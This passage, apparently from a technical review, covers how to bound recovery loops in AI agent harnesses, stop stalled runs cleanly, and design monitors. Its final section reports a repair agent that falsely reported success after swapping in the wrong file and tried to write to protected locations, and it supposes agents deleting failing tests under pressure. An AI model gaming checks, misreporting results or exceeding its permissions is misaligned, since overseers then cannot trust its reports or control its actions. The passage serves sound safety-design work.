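Recovery can itself become a loop. Suppose the agent reduces 12 failing tests to nine and then stalls. The monitor raises an alarm, restores the original code, and sets *best* back to 12 and *count* back to 0. The agent reaches nine by the same route and stalls again. This can repeat forever, because after each rollback the monitor counts the same three new lows as progress.

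Guo and colleagues gave RADAgent four levels of recovery: a quick fix, a retry after the fix, a restart of the whole stage, and a separate repair agent. The design allows one restart before the repair agent takes over, but when they removed a file that the stage needed and left no backup, the system tried the stage five times and ran out of time without calling the repair agent.

A limit on the number of recoveries restores the guarantee, as the limit on resets did for newly discovered work. If the monitor allows at most *R* recoveries, and the potential is never above *V*ₘₐₓ at the start of the run or just after a recovery, the whole run lasts at most

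(*R* + 1) · (*V*ₘₐₓ + 1) · *W* steps.

With *R* = 2 recoveries, a maximum of 12 failing tests and a window of 8, the limit is 3 · 13 · 8 = 312 steps. The first alarm after the last recovery has to stop the run. If the monitor pauses for up to *C* steps during each recovery, the limit rises by *R* · *C*.

A monitor can often do better by saving a snapshot of the work at each new low and returning to the latest one. The potential then equals *best*, so the monitor restarts only the count. It never counts the same progress twice, so a run has at most *V*₀ new lows, where *V*₀ is the starting potential. New lows and the *R* recoveries together restart the count at most *V*₀ + *R* times, so the run lasts at most (*V*₀ + *R* + 1) · *W* steps. In the example, the limit is 120 steps instead of 312.

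With this method, the operator can also renew the allowance of *R* recoveries at every new low. Each low then takes at most *R* + 1 windows. The total is again at most 312 steps, but the run can use up to 26 recoveries instead of two. Renewal is safe here because the number of new lows is limited. If the operator renewed the allowance whenever the agent seemed to have recovered, the run could go on forever.

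Returning to the best state doesn't help if that state is a dead end. The agent then has to go back further, the monitor has to raise *best*, and the larger limit applies.

The harness must store its count of recoveries where no recovery can reset it. If a restart deletes the count, every new attempt gets a full allowance of recoveries. LoopRoute sets no separate limit on how often the language model can help and relies on its cap of 100 actions. Magentic-One likewise lets the operator set a maximum number of attempts or a time limit.

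### Stopping cleanly

If the run is still stalled when the allowance runs out, the harness has to stop it, but stopping a process abruptly can create new faults. In one RADAgent case, someone had killed an earlier run while it was renaming files, which left some pairs with one file missing. The repair agent had to recreate the missing files before the pipeline could continue. In another case, a file left over from a previous run made a later stage fail.

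A cleaner stop could go as follows:

1. Refuse new actions. Let actions in progress finish, or cancel them after a short deadline.
2. Save the trace, the latest version of the work and the snapshot from the best low. The latest version may contain a useful half-finished change even if more of its tests fail.
3. List every change the agent started in an outside system, and ask that system whether the change took effect.
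4. Complete or undo the half-finished changes, and tell a person about the ones that allow neither.
5. Shut down servers and remote jobs that the agent started, unless someone still needs them.
6. Write a report from the recorded evidence.

The third item matters because an action may have taken effect even if no reply arrived. If a payment request times out, the payment may already have gone through, and sending the request again could charge the customer twice. Some payment systems accept an identifier with each request and ignore a second request with the same identifier, so the harness can repeat the request safely.

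A stalled run can also leave related actions incomplete. Suppose the agent has moved a meeting but stalls before it tells the participants. The harness could complete the change by sending the notices, or it could move the meeting back. Doing neither would be worse, because people would turn up at the wrong time. The harness should therefore have a list, before the run starts, of which actions belong together and how to reverse each one. It can't reverse an email, so the best it can do is send a correction or ask a person to send one.

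The report should separate what the agent completed, what it didn't do and what remains unknown. For the repair task, it might list three of the 12 tests as passing and nine as failing, and note that the number of failures last reached a new low at step 9. Magentic-One ends with either a final answer or its best guess. A guess can be useful, but the harness should label it as a guess, because the user may otherwise mistake a stopped run for a finished one.

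### Does pressure to make progress cause harm?

An agent that has to show progress might delete a failing test or take a risk it would otherwise avoid. Agents can game a measure even without an alarm, and a reminder that they are running out of time could make this more likely.

None of the studies above tested whether alarms have this effect. The closest evidence comes from RADAgent. When Guo and colleagues gave it a corrupt data file, the repair agent replaced the file with the wrong one, and the stage reported success. They had turned off the independent output check to study recovery by itself. In two of its nine uses, the repair agent also tried to write to protected locations, once to rebuild an index beside the reference genome and once to put a file in a different project. It eventually reported both faults as unfixable.

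These cases show that an agent can take bad actions while trying to recover, but not that pressure caused those actions, because no one compared the agent with one under less pressure. To test this properly, researchers could give agents the same stalled runs with and without a warning, then count deleted tests, forbidden writes and false claims of success.

The concern is still plausible enough to affect the design. A reminder that forbids the current action should give the agent an honest alternative, such as reporting what is blocking the work. Otherwise, an agent waiting for a slow job might start a second copy just to do something different. The monitor can also respond without telling the agent. LoopRoute leaves the rejected action out of the history, so Jev isn't shown that it triggered an alarm.

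When an alarm triggers a recovery, the agent's permissions matter more than the wording of its instructions. RADAgent's repair agent can edit files that the ordinary agents can't, so the system grants more power when its agents are already in trouble. Guo and colleagues limit the repair agent to one fix at a time and keep the original data off limits. Any harness that gives an agent extra permissions for a recovery should withdraw them afterwards and run its independent checks before accepting the result.
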